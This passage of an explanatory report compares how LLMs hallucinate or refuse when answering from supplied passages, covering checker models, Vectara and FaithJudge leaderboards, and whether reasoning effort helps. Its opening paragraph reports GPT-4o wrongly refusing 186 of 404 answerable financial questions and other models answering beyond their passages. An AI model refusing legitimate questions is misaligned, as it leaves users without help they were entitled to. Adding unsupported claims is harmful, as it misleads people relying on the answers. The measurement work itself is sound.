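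The choice of model affects how often a system errs and what kinds of errors it makes. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same 404 financial conversations with passages and had GPT-5 mini label the answers. GPT-4o wrongly refused 186 times, and Gemini only three times. But Gemini answered 44 questions whose passages lacked the answer, compared with 14 for GPT-4o. Leaving out the refusals, GPT-5 mini labeled about 7% of GPT-4o's responses and 16% of Gemini's as containing hallucinations. A bank worried about wrong advice might reasonably choose a different model from a shop worried about unhelpful replies.

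An operator can also have a second model check each answer before the user sees it. On the same benchmark, where half of the answers contain an inserted hallucination, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 84% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 11% of the sound ones. At the 21.9% hallucination rate estimated for the Korean service, it would catch about 18 of the 22 hallucinated answers in every 100. It would also flag about nine sound answers, so about a third of its warnings would be false. Natural errors may be harder to catch than inserted ones.

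### Does more reasoning make answers more faithful?

Reasoning could help a model compare its passages before it answers. In the experiments on snowballing, working through the steps first prevented most of the errors. Reasoning could also introduce errors, because it gives the model more chances to add material from memory or draw conclusions that go beyond the passages.

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval systems and hallucination detectors, publishes a leaderboard that seems to support the second view. In the current version, models summarize more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens using only the given text, and Vectara's own detection model scores each summary. When the company introduced this version in late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6%, and the reasoning models GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. The small, cheap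 Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%.

More recent figures come secondhand from the software vendor CodingFleet, which lists leaderboard hallucination rates of 5.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. It also says reasoning modes make models hallucinate two to three times as often. But CodingFleet draws on two benchmarks, and the second rewards models for admitting what they don't know, which is different from staying faithful to a passage.

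The models on the leaderboard differ in much more than reasoning. Vectara's prompt also tells them not to infer anything, so a summary that draws a sound conclusion from the text breaks that instruction even though it is faithful by the definition used here. Vectara doesn't report how much each model copied, and Flash-Lite may have scored well partly because it stayed closer to the articles.

A second leaderboard ranks reasoning models quite differently. It uses FaithJudge, the judge that is given human-marked examples, and covers question answering as well as summaries. The table shows selected rates from the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025).

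| Reasoning models | Hallucination rate | Other models | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | GPT-4.1 | 11.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 9.8% | GPT-4o | 15.9% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.5% | Llama 3.3 70B | 16.4% |

The reasoning models mostly did better on FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues developed at Vectara, partly because of the limitations of existing detectors. The two benchmarks use different texts and judges, and they give opposite impressions of reasoning models even though both come from Vectara. Both sets of results predate Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

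Tests from outside Vectara are also mixed. For both laws in the legal experiment by Das and colleagues, the reasoning model GPT-5 had lower claim rates than GPT-4 when both used BM25, the retriever that found better passages, but higher rates when both used E5. Perhaps GPT-5 uses good passages better but fills gaps in poor ones more readily, though the two models differ in many other ways.

Setiawan's test is closer to what an operator needs, because it varied the reasoning within each model. The models answered slightly less often when they reasoned first, whether the passages were good or misleading. However, the test used a prompt to make them reason, not an effort setting.

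These results don't justify a general rule for raising or lowering the effort level to reduce hallucination. Anthropic tells developers to retest the levels when they move from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5, because each level now allots a different amount of reasoning than before. A team can test two levels on the same questions and passages, which takes fewer answers than comparing separate samples if both levels mostly fail on the same questions. It should also record how long the answers are and how much they copy from the passages.
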